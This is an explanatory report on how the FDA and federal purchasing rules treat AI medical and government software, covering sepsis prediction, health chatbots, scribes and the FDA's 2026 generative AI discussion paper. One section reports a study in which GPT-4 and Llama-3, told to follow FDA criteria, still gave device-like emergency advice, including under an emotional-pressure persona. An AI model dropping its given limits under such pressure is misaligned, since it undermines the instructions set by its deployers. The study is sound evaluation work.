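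The part about citations is more convincing. A doctor would have to open every source to find the bad one, and a tool that saves time only when nobody checks it does not meet the spirit of the fourth criterion. But the statute is about the basis for the recommendation, which need not mean the model's internal calculations. If a program quotes the relevant guideline, links to it and shows the patient's matching test results, a doctor can judge the recommendation without knowing anything about probabilities. The FDA's guidance allows AI as a method and calls only for a summary of the approach, in detail suited to the user.

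In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 would stay within the FDA's decision-support criteria if told to. One set of instructions gave the model these criteria, and another added examples of device and non-device decision support. The researchers then posed preventive-care and emergency scenarios in several fields of medicine.

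In the preventive scenarios, every final answer stayed within the criteria. Llama-3 sometimes began to display device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests a separate filter was at work. In the emergency scenarios, however, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 100% of its answers and Llama-3 in 52% when the criteria were their only instructions.

The researchers also posed as a desperate medical intern who needed help with a patient. GPT-4 then gave device-like advice in 80% of its answers when it had only the criteria, and in 68% when it also had the examples. For Llama-3 the figures were 36% and 76%, so adding examples seems to have made it less compliant. All these percentages are multiples of four, which is consistent with 25 answers per condition. With so few answers, a result of 52% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so only the larger differences are informative.

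The advice was medically sound. In an emergency, a person needs the specific, urgent answer that makes software a device, so a model that obeyed the FDA's criteria perfectly would be less helpful. The experiment undermines the idea that a company can keep a general-purpose model out of the device category by adding an instruction to the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the models were dangerous. The emergency answers would still fall in the device category under the January 2026 changes, because urgent decision support still fails the fourth criterion.

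GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, and both are now several generations old. Newer models follow instructions better, which should help them stay within the FDA's criteria, but they may also be more willing to give direct medical answers. In 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou asked successive models medical questions and counted how often the answers contained a medical disclaimer. The share fell from about 26% for models from 2022 to about 1% for models from 2025. A missing disclaimer doesn't make an answer device-like, and those models had no instructions to follow the criteria. But the trend gives no reason to assume that newer models would stay within the criteria on their own, and testing this would require repeating the Weissman experiment.

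### The Epic sepsis model

There is evidence from an older kind of AI of what can happen when a prediction tool reaches patients without FDA review. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many of the largest US hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool calculates a score every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

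Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but Epic never obtained FDA clearance for it. The model appears to be a device under the agency's published interpretation. The FDA's list of device functions includes software that analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a health professional. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

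The guidance is not binding and does not name Epic's model. One could also argue that Epic supplies only a score, and each hospital decides whether to turn it into an alarm. FDA staff said in March 2026 that an alert is not automatically a device and that a single risk score may qualify for enforcement discretion. But sepsis can kill within hours, and the score is meant to make doctors act sooner, so the model seems unlikely to meet the fourth criterion.

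The best-known test of the model is a 2021 external validation by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

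With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate roughly eight patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Alerts are most useful for patients whose doctors have not already acted, and the model flagged 183 such patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases.

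Epic objected that the study had not accounted for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The study also covered only one hospital system, and results depend on how researchers define the start of sepsis. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it cannot raise the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. Retraining the model on data from a hospital's own patients could raise it.

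In 2022, STAT, a medical news site, reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended exactly that. In a second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran and colleagues found another problem with how people had measured the tool's performance. Its predictions looked good over the whole hospital stay, with an AUC of about 0.87, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as chance before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It had apparently been picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection.

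Premarket review might have caught some of this. A reviewer of a sepsis alert could have asked for results from hospitals that had not contributed training data, and for predictions made before treatment began. But a reviewer who accepted Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 would have had little reason to refuse the model. The Michigan researchers found the problem by running the model on their own patients' data, which any large hospital could have done before switching it on.

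Another company, Prenosis, sought FDA review for a similar tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses AI to help doctors assess a patient's risk of sepsis. The FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2024, treating AI software for predicting sepsis as a new kind of product, years after hospitals began using Epic's model.

Nothing in this history suggests that Epic hid the model from the FDA. Researchers published studies of it in leading journals, and the agency wrote guidance that describes its function almost exactly. If the guidance is right, the FDA's failure has been tolerating an unauthorized device for years, rather than being misled about one.

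### Consumer health chatbots

Epic sold its model to hospitals, where a professional could ignore a bad alert, but chatbots such as ChatGPT give health information directly to the public. The decision-support exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so the chatbots' makers argue instead that their products have no medical purpose and therefore don't meet the definition of a device.

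OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA issued its two new guidances. The service lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. In its announcement, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It said the service was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, also bar customers from using its products to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, but this rule does not stop the model from answering.

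General-purpose models commonly come with statements that they are not medical devices. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, observes that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions anyway. The legal significance of this use depends on whether the company intended it. A medical textbook is not a device, even if readers diagnose themselves with it. Similarly, a phone light becomes a device only when its maker promotes it to doctors. A chatbot that answers questions about cooking, tax and headaches can therefore reasonably be considered a general tool. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a 2025 review, describes this as a gap in regulation, because a model can avoid device rules if its developer did not design it for medical purposes.

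The claim that software is not a medical device gets weaker as the product becomes more medical. If a company builds a separate health service, invites users to upload their records and has doctors help shape the answers, those choices are considerable evidence about the product's purpose. In an essay for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Martin and Peile argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They call it an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. The rule on intended use supports their argument because it lets the agency consider a product's design as well as its maker's statements.

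OpenAI's best answer is that explaining a lab result or preparing questions for an appointment is neither diagnosis nor treatment. That is plausible for many conversations, but less so when a user describes chest pain and asks whether to go to the hospital. A regulator could decide that some of the chatbot's functions are devices and others are not, as it does for other software, but a chatbot provides all of them through the same interface.

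Software that analyzes images is easier to classify, because the FDA counts any image as a medical image if software analyzes it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reads the 2026 guidance to mean that online AI services that interpret medical images for consumers generally fall under the FDA's authority. In October 2024, Elon Musk publicly invited people to submit X-rays, PET scans and MRI scans for analysis by Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. An invitation like that from the head of a company can establish an intended use, regardless of the terms of service.

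Chatbots that act as therapists raise the same problem. The wellness policy allows a company to offer a chatbot for relaxation or stress management, but the same product may give a user with severe depression something very like therapy. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that regulators should treat LLMs as medical devices when they provide therapy-like functions, and cites documented harms, including suicides. On this view, a chatbot's function should count for more than its maker's label. Regulators would still need to distinguish therapy from ordinary sympathetic conversation, which is hard to do from transcripts and harder before a product goes on sale.

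ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of health chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. According to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*, ECRI noted that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare and sometimes give dangerous answers. ECRI based the ranking on the judgment of engineers, clinicians and other specialists, not on a count of injuries. The ranking also can't show whether people would be better off without chatbots, since many would otherwise search the web or get no advice.

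### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note. One of the best known is DAX Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary Nuance, which works inside Epic's record software. The stated purpose of these tools is to reduce paperwork. Doctors spend hours a day on notes, and few would call their notes a medical device.

US law partly supports that description. Congress excluded patient-record software from the definition of a device, unless its purpose is to interpret or analyze the records for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's decision-support guidance lists patient summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion. But Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) finds that, apart from the radiology example, the guidance does not address the wider range of documentation tools now entering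 clinics. Developers have to work out for themselves whether each function is non-device decision support, falls under enforcement discretion or needs review.

But a summary requires judgment. Over a 15-minute visit, a patient may mention a sore knee, a new cough and a father who died of a heart attack at 50. The scribe has to select what goes in the note. If it leaves out the father's death, the next doctor to estimate the patient's heart risk will start from an incomplete record, even though the scribe made no recommendation.

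Even plain transcription can introduce errors. In a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder, and their long pauses seem to provoke such errors, so the rate in an ordinary clinic could be lower. In a scribe that combines a transcription model with a language model, either model can make mistakes. In a randomized trial of two scribes at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, doctors reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

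The usual safeguard is that the doctor reads and signs the note. Human review has less to support it here than under the fourth criterion, where a doctor can compare a treatment recommendation with a guideline. To check a note, the doctor has to remember the conversation, perhaps at the end of a day with 20 patients, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement. A scribe also saves less time if the doctor checks its notes closely.

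Scribe makers are adding functions that are closer to clinical decisions, such as suggesting diagnoses and drafting orders. A scribe that proposes a diagnosis from the conversation does more than keep records, but under the January 2026 policy it might still avoid review if the diagnosis is the only clinically appropriate one and the doctor has time to consider its basis.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, by contrast distinguished tools that only transcribe speech from those that also use generative AI to summarize it, in its April 2025 guidance on what it calls ambient scribing. Tools that summarize are likely to be medical devices, and NHS England asks for them to have at least Class I status with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator. Hospitals and general practices must also assess a scribe's clinical safety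 and data protection before they use it. In June 2025 NHS England warned that some products were widely used without meeting its requirements.

So the same scribe can be a record-keeping tool in the United States and a medical device in England. The English view seems closer to what the software does, since condensing a consultation can change a patient's care. But the practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because in Britain the maker of an ordinary Class I device declares its own compliance and registers the product with the MHRA, and no outside body examines it before sale. Device status gives the NHS a registered manufacturer that must keep technical records and report serious incidents.

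## Products admitted before or without full review

The FDA also postpones or waives review of software that it does regard as a medical device. Sometimes it does this because a company may update its software every few weeks and the agency could not review each version. In other cases, the FDA wants patients to get a product sooner and expects to learn from its use how well it works.

### Changes to a cleared device

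A 510(k) clearance covers the version of the device that the FDA reviewed. Under federal regulations, the maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change requires one. If not, it records its reasons in its own files, which the FDA might not see until an inspection.

In 2017 guidance, the FDA listed questions for device makers to ask about software changes. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only restores the device to its cleared specification, normally needs no submission. For other changes, the maker asks whether the new version could cause serious harm in a new way, whether it needs a new safeguard against such harm, and whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance. If any answer is yes, the maker probably needs a new 510(k).

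A significant improvement can also require a new submission. If a company retrains its mammogram program on more images to find more cancers, it may have to wait months for the FDA to clear the version it believes is better, while hospitals keep using the old one.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid that delay. The maker describes in its original submission the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. For the mammogram program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the program still finds at least 88% of cancers in a fixed set of test cases. If a new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission.

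The FDA began authorizing these plans as early as 2020, but Congress did not explicitly give it the power to do so until December 2022, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress also required that any other company citing such a device as a predicate compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for the next device.

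The tests in a plan can become easier to pass when a company repeats them. If a company trains 20 versions of a program that each really find 90% of cancers, and tests them all on the same 300 cancers, the best version could score about 93% by luck. It could score somewhat less if the versions tend to miss the same cancers. The company might then sincerely report an improvement that doesn't exist. Fresh test cases for each release would solve this, but they cost money, and the company has to commit to them in the plan.

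### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative AI products run on a foundation model, a broadly capable model that can support many different products. Often another company owns the model. The device maker sends the user's words to that supplier's computers and gets an answer back. The supplier may update or retire the model for reasons unrelated to medicine.

The device maker is still responsible for its product, including any component someone else changed, but it can't assess a change it doesn't know about. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that makers often have little information about a supplier's model, including its design, training methods and data. It adds that, as of November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any device that keeps learning in use. A device that doesn't learn in use can still change in much the same way if a supplier replaces the model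 it relies on.

One remedy is a contract that requires the supplier to keep a particular version available and to give notice before changing it. The maker can also test for changes. In October 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night, as it recounts in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A nightly test would catch a large drop in accuracy within a day, but patients would already be using the changed model by then, and the test could easily miss a new error that occurs once in several thousand conversations.

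A model's retirement is harder to deal with than an update. A maker that learns its model will be retired in three months has to test a replacement, decide whether it needs a new 510(k), and perhaps wait for clearance. If it runs out of time, it has to either offer an uncleared product or offer none. UpDoc's change plan, for instance, doesn't cover replacing its language model.

### The TEMPO pilot

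When a device has a change control plan, the FDA still reviews the original version before sale. Under TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot the FDA announced in December 2025, the first version of a device can reach patients without that review.

TEMPO works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that pays organizations for technology-supported care of patients with chronic conditions and bases part of the payment on whether they get better. Under TEMPO, a maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorization. In return, the maker collects data on how the product performs in real use and shares it with the FDA.

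The FDA planned to choose up to about 10 makers in each of four areas. The first covers early heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes, and the second covers established ones, such as diabetes. The third covers chronic muscle and joint pain, and the fourth covers depression and anxiety. The first participant joined the pilot in July 2026, and in September the FDA reportedly admitted products that use generative AI.

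TEMPO has a clear advantage over the FDA's January 2026 policies on decision support and wellness products, because under TEMPO the FDA selects the participants, knows what they are selling, and can ask for results.

Those results may be hard to interpret, however. People often join a blood pressure program after an unusually high reading, and their next reading would tend to be lower even if the app did nothing. A rise in the share of patients with healthy readings is therefore weak evidence without a comparison group. The payment measures also concern benefits, so they could miss a chatbot that improves the average patient's mood but gives dangerous advice to a few. Finding those cases requires reviewing the conversations.

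In November 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq, the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical language model that doctors would prescribe as a stand-alone treatment for major depression. Its questions covered premarket evidence, suitable measures of benefit, monitoring and labeling. Only a month later, it invited applications for a pilot in which a depression product could reach patients before the agency had settled those questions. This is defensible as a way to get the answers, but the patients would be helping to produce the evidence that premarket review normally requires, so they should know that the FDA has not authorized the product.

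### The petition to exempt radiology AI

TEMPO admits selected companies for a limited purpose. In 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes AI for reading scans, petitioned the FDA for a broader change. It requested a full 510(k) exemption for several kinds of AI software that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritize disease. To qualify, a company would already need a clearance for the same kind of device and would have to monitor its new products after sale.

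There is a reasonable case for letting some AI medical software skip full review. The FDA has cleared hundreds of these programs, so it knows the common problems, and a company that has been through the process knows how to run the tests. If these months-long reviews rarely uncover problems, the FDA could spend its time on less familiar products.

The American College of Radiology, which represents radiologists, opposed the petition. A company's earlier clearance is better evidence about the company than about its next model. A firm with an excellent program for broken wrists may have poor training data for lung nodules, yet both programs could belong to the same broad category. Kim's examples of retraining suggest that even two models from one team can perform differently.

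An exemption from 510(k) does not cancel a category's special controls. A company selling triage software would still have to test it, but no FDA reviewer would read the results before hospitals began using the software. For an image analyzer in a category with no AI-specific controls, almost no written testing requirements would remain. The public would also lose the 510(k) summary, which is often the only place a maker publishes its accuracy figures. An exemption limited to categories with strong testing rules, and conditional on publishing the results, would avoid the worst of these problems.

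### The discussion paper of August 2026

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA published on August 18, 2026, is about how to review products that are hard to test fully in advance. The agency states on its page for the paper that none of it is policy. The 30-page paper has 26 questions for the public.

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two scales, the first of which is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A risk score for future heart trouble is at the first level, and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is at the second.

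The other scale measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit ranks high, even though it is only information. Even the most independent functions would not all get the same scrutiny, because autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

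The FDA would look at how the output affects the user's behavior. In its view, adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer does not make it less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction, so the agency is considering judging products on entire realistic conversations. It may rank functions for patients higher than the same functions for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

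UpDoc's insulin app probably belongs at the second position on the scale of independence, because it tells a patient how much insulin to take. There is a case for the third, since a doctor sets the rules, but the doctor doesn't approve each dose. The app ranks high for harm because the FDA's examples place advice on adjusting insulin there. The FDA cleared it without clinical testing, but under the paper's approach, UpDoc would have to test the whole product as patients use it, including the conversation.

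This would improve on a system in which so much depends on an old product's name. But Covington points out that the grid doesn't settle whether a function is a device, how much evidence each region would require, or how it corresponds to Classes I to III. The first omission matters most here, because a chatbot that its maker calls a wellness tool or a record-keeping aid would never be placed on the grid unless the FDA disagreed with that label. Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies that have treated their generative AI tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider.

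### Benchmarks and clinical confirmation

The paper also details the two-stage competency assessment that the FDA is considering for premarket review. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency cited two recent studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The studies propose an equivalent for AI of medical training, licensing exams and supervised practice.

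The first stage is benchmarking, or running the product through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the product's purpose and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Delays, false reassurance and needless trips to the hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Trick prompts, emotional pressure, long conversations and excessive refusals |
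| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Follow-up questions and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
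| Clinical skill | Communication | Language that patients can understand, and coercive language |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Repeated or reworded questions, and information in a different order |
| Generalizability | Patient groups | Dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Multi-step tasks | Errors in other software, and human approval before irreversible steps |

The maker would set its methods and passing scores in advance, and the people judging the answers would be independent of both the maker and the model's supplier. An LLM could also judge the answers, and it would be expected to be equally independent. But two models can miss the same errors, so human experts would still need to check a sample of the LLM's judgments.

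The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take one of five forms. In order of increasing rigor, the maker could:

- run the product on records of real patients
- run it silently in a working clinic, where nobody acts on its output (a "shadow deployment")
- have trained actors play patients
- have clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- carry out a prospective study, perhaps a randomized trial

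The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study. A shadow deployment can show whether a product's advice matches what doctors did, but not whether people follow the advice or misunderstand it. For a product that talks to patients, testing with actors playing patients may be more informative, because they can be vague, change their story or mention the important symptom last.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device expert at a law firm, observes that the two stages amount to the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the FDA has skipped an earlier problem: how a maker should specify what a generative product is supposed to do. Without that specification, there is no basis for setting a passing score. The specification is easy to write for UpDoc's fixed dosing rules, but a conversation about chest pain has many acceptable answers.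 For such cases, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. Those standards can differ a great deal, and the paper doesn't choose between them.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking whether performance declines as patients or models change.

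Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring keeps working after the product changes and catches failures no study would have predicted. The firm sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about changing products is sound.

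How well monitoring after release can replace premarket testing depends on how common the errors are. A hypothetical app that handles 300,000 conversations about chest pain a month and gives false reassurance in 1 of every 10,000 would mislead 30 people a month. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 random conversations a month, they would find such an error about once every ten months, after roughly 300 people had received the wrong advice. A premarket test of 1,000 conversations would also have had about a 90% chance of missing the problem, so skipping it would have made little difference.

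If the app makes the error in 1 of every 50 conversations, the same premarket test would find about 20 errors before anyone used the app. The reviewers would also notice the error within a month of launch, but by then about 6,000 people would have received bad advice. Monitoring can replace a premarket study that would be impractically large, but it is a poor replacement for one of moderate size. Reviewers could improve on random sampling by starting with conversations that preceded an emergency visit, if the maker could obtain hospital records.

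Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. In earlier guidance on De Novo and premarket approval, the agency suggested that data gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence for a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept that in practice. Kayla Cristales, an attorney at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up relying heavily on companies for updates on their devices.

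### A file on the foundation model

The FDA has raised the idea of a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" for models that device makers get from suppliers. The supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the supplier's permission. They could then rely on facts about the model that the supplier won't disclose to customers.

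According to Innolitics, the file might describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. It would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

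The commitment to announce updates would probably be the most valuable part, because it addresses the problem a device maker can't solve alone. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company with millions of customers may not care much about a few medical ones. Innolitics hopes suppliers will compete for medical business by offering such files. That seems possible if several suppliers have models of similar quality, and less likely if one is clearly ahead.

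The FDA has also asked when a change to the model should need its approval. The law firm Arnold & Porter says the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. Requiring authorization first would be unworkable if the supplier updated its model for everyone on a fixed date and didn't keep the old version running.

### What the commenters want

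The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, health providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed business position. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, suppliers of foundation models and health systems, supports the two scales as a guide to risk and evidence. It does not want them to become a "de facto new classification system", because the law already determines a device's class, its predicate and its route to market. It also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it.

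The Chamber warns that sharp lines on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. The history of Class II and the decision-support criteria suggests that the Chamber is right. It proposes objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually with risk. Gradual requirements would reduce the benefit of landing just below a line, but clear criteria could make it easier to do so, since a company can aim more precisely at a boundary it can see.

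The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that a product has general, humanlike ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. Several of the FDA's ten elements are already tasks of that kind, so the disagreement is partly about the name. But a name can mislead patients, for example if a company advertises that its product "passed a competency assessment."

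Provider groups are more concerned about who takes the blame. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that they want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This conflicts with the FDA's old reliance on "competent human intervention". Whoever is responsible, monitoring will need the developer's records of what the model told a patient and the hospital's records of what happened to the patient afterward.

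The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Nearly everyone in the debate could agree with that, but the groups differ over how much proof a maker should need before selling a product.

### Whether the FDA has the authority

The FDA expressly left open whether existing law allows it to do all this. Lenz thinks the ideas for premarket review appear to fit within current processes but the postmarket controls may require new powers. Under the FDA's quality rules, a maker must verify a product again if its design changes after release. But a generative product's performance can decline without any distinct change, for example because different patients start using it, and the rules don't clearly require the maker to test it again when that happens.

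Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts also worry about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. A product that examines a patient's history, reaches a diagnosis and prescribes a drug does work that normally requires a state license. The FDA can plausibly answer that software for diagnosis and treatment has always met the definition of a device. But FDA clearance would not necessarily settle whether state law allows the software to prescribe.

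In comments on an earlier advisory meeting, AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, said the FDA's powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

A formal policy may take years. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, as it did with the first change control plans. If it does the same for generative AI, companies will learn what evidence it requires mostly from the products it clears and their public summaries, which may not mention a language model.

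## Government purchases of AI as ordinary commercial software

Federal agencies themselves make the main checks on the AI they use in their own work, such as software for sorting benefit claims. They check a product when they buy it and again when they put it to use. No regulator examines these products the way the FDA reviews some medical software before it can be sold. Federal purchasing rules require fewer checks on commercial products, so sellers have a reason to present an AI system as one.

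### What agencies skip for commercial products

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, defines a commercial product as one "of a type" that private organizations or the public customarily use, and that a company has sold or offered to the public. A product that evolved from a commercial one can also qualify, even if it isn't on the market yet. This is a little like the 510(k) route, where a new product gets lighter treatment because of an older one. The contracting officer, who signs the contract for the agency, decides whether a product qualifies.

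An agency buying a commercial product does not ask the seller to certify its costs. It normally relies on the seller's quality control instead of testing the product before delivery. For software, it accepts the license the seller offers to everyone, unless the terms conflict with federal law or don't meet the agency's needs. Commercial information technology is also exempt from the Buy American Act, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

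Congress wrote most of these exceptions in the 1990s because special government requirements had raised prices and discouraged ordinary companies from bidding. It reasoned that private customers already do much of the checking, since they stop buying products that cost too much or keep failing. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to simplify the purchasing rules further, and by December the Commerce Department (2025) had adopted rewritten text for parts 1 through 53 of the FAR.

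The argument works well for a word processor, which a federal employee uses much as anyone else does. It is weaker when an agency uses a product for something private customers never do. Millions of satisfied users are good evidence that a chatbot can draft a letter, but little evidence that it can judge disability claims, because few of them have used it for that.

### Duties that depend on use

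In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed two memos on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), here called the "use memo", covers how agencies use AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), the "purchasing memo", covers how they buy it.

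The strictest duties in the use memo apply to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's rights, on access to housing, credit, jobs or government services, on health and safety, or on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding on federal benefits.

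AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. This rule is stricter than the exclusion for clinical decision support, which applies only if a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. An agency can still argue that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. If the use is on OMB's list, an official must submit that conclusion in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

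For high-impact AI, an agency has to:

- test it before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions
- write an impact assessment, which someone uninvolved in the development reviews and an official signs to accept the risk
- monitor its performance and any harm after deployment
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
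- let users and the public give feedback

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. An agency without access to a vendor's code or model can test the product by sending it queries and examining the answers, so buying a closed commercial product doesn't excuse the agency from the tests.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could classify a large or lengthy deployment as one.

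Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the high-impact category combines two Biden administration categories, one for AI that affects rights and one for AI that affects safety. OMB does not appear to have replaced either 2025 memo. In December 2025 it added another, M-26-04, on keeping LLMs factual and politically neutral. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, still cited M-25-22 as current policy in its August 2026 *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*.

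### The exclusion for embedded AI

The purchasing memo covers contracts for which an agency invited bids on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts that it renews or extends after that date. The agency must involve specialists, such as privacy and cybersecurity experts, and judge early whether it is likely to use the product for high-impact decisions. It must test the products on offer as far as practical. The contract must allow regular evaluations, ideally with test data that the vendor can't see, and bar the vendor from training its commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent.

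The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 has an exclusion for common commercial products with AI built into them. Navigation apps and word processors are two examples. When agencies judge whether a product fits this exclusion, OMB tells them to consider whether it is widely available to the public without features specialized or customized for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI.

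Under this test, a word processor that corrects grammar and suggests text would probably be exempt. OMB adds that one used mainly for its AI would probably be covered. But the test depends on how much else the product does, not on how powerful its AI is. An office suite with email and spreadsheets will always have substantial non-AI purposes, even if its vendor replaces the grammar checker with a frontier model.

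The exclusion also weakens one of the more useful ideas in OMB's memo, that agencies should consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a product under contract. Notice would help most with products that had little or no AI when the agency bought them, but many of those are exempt, so their contracts need not require it.

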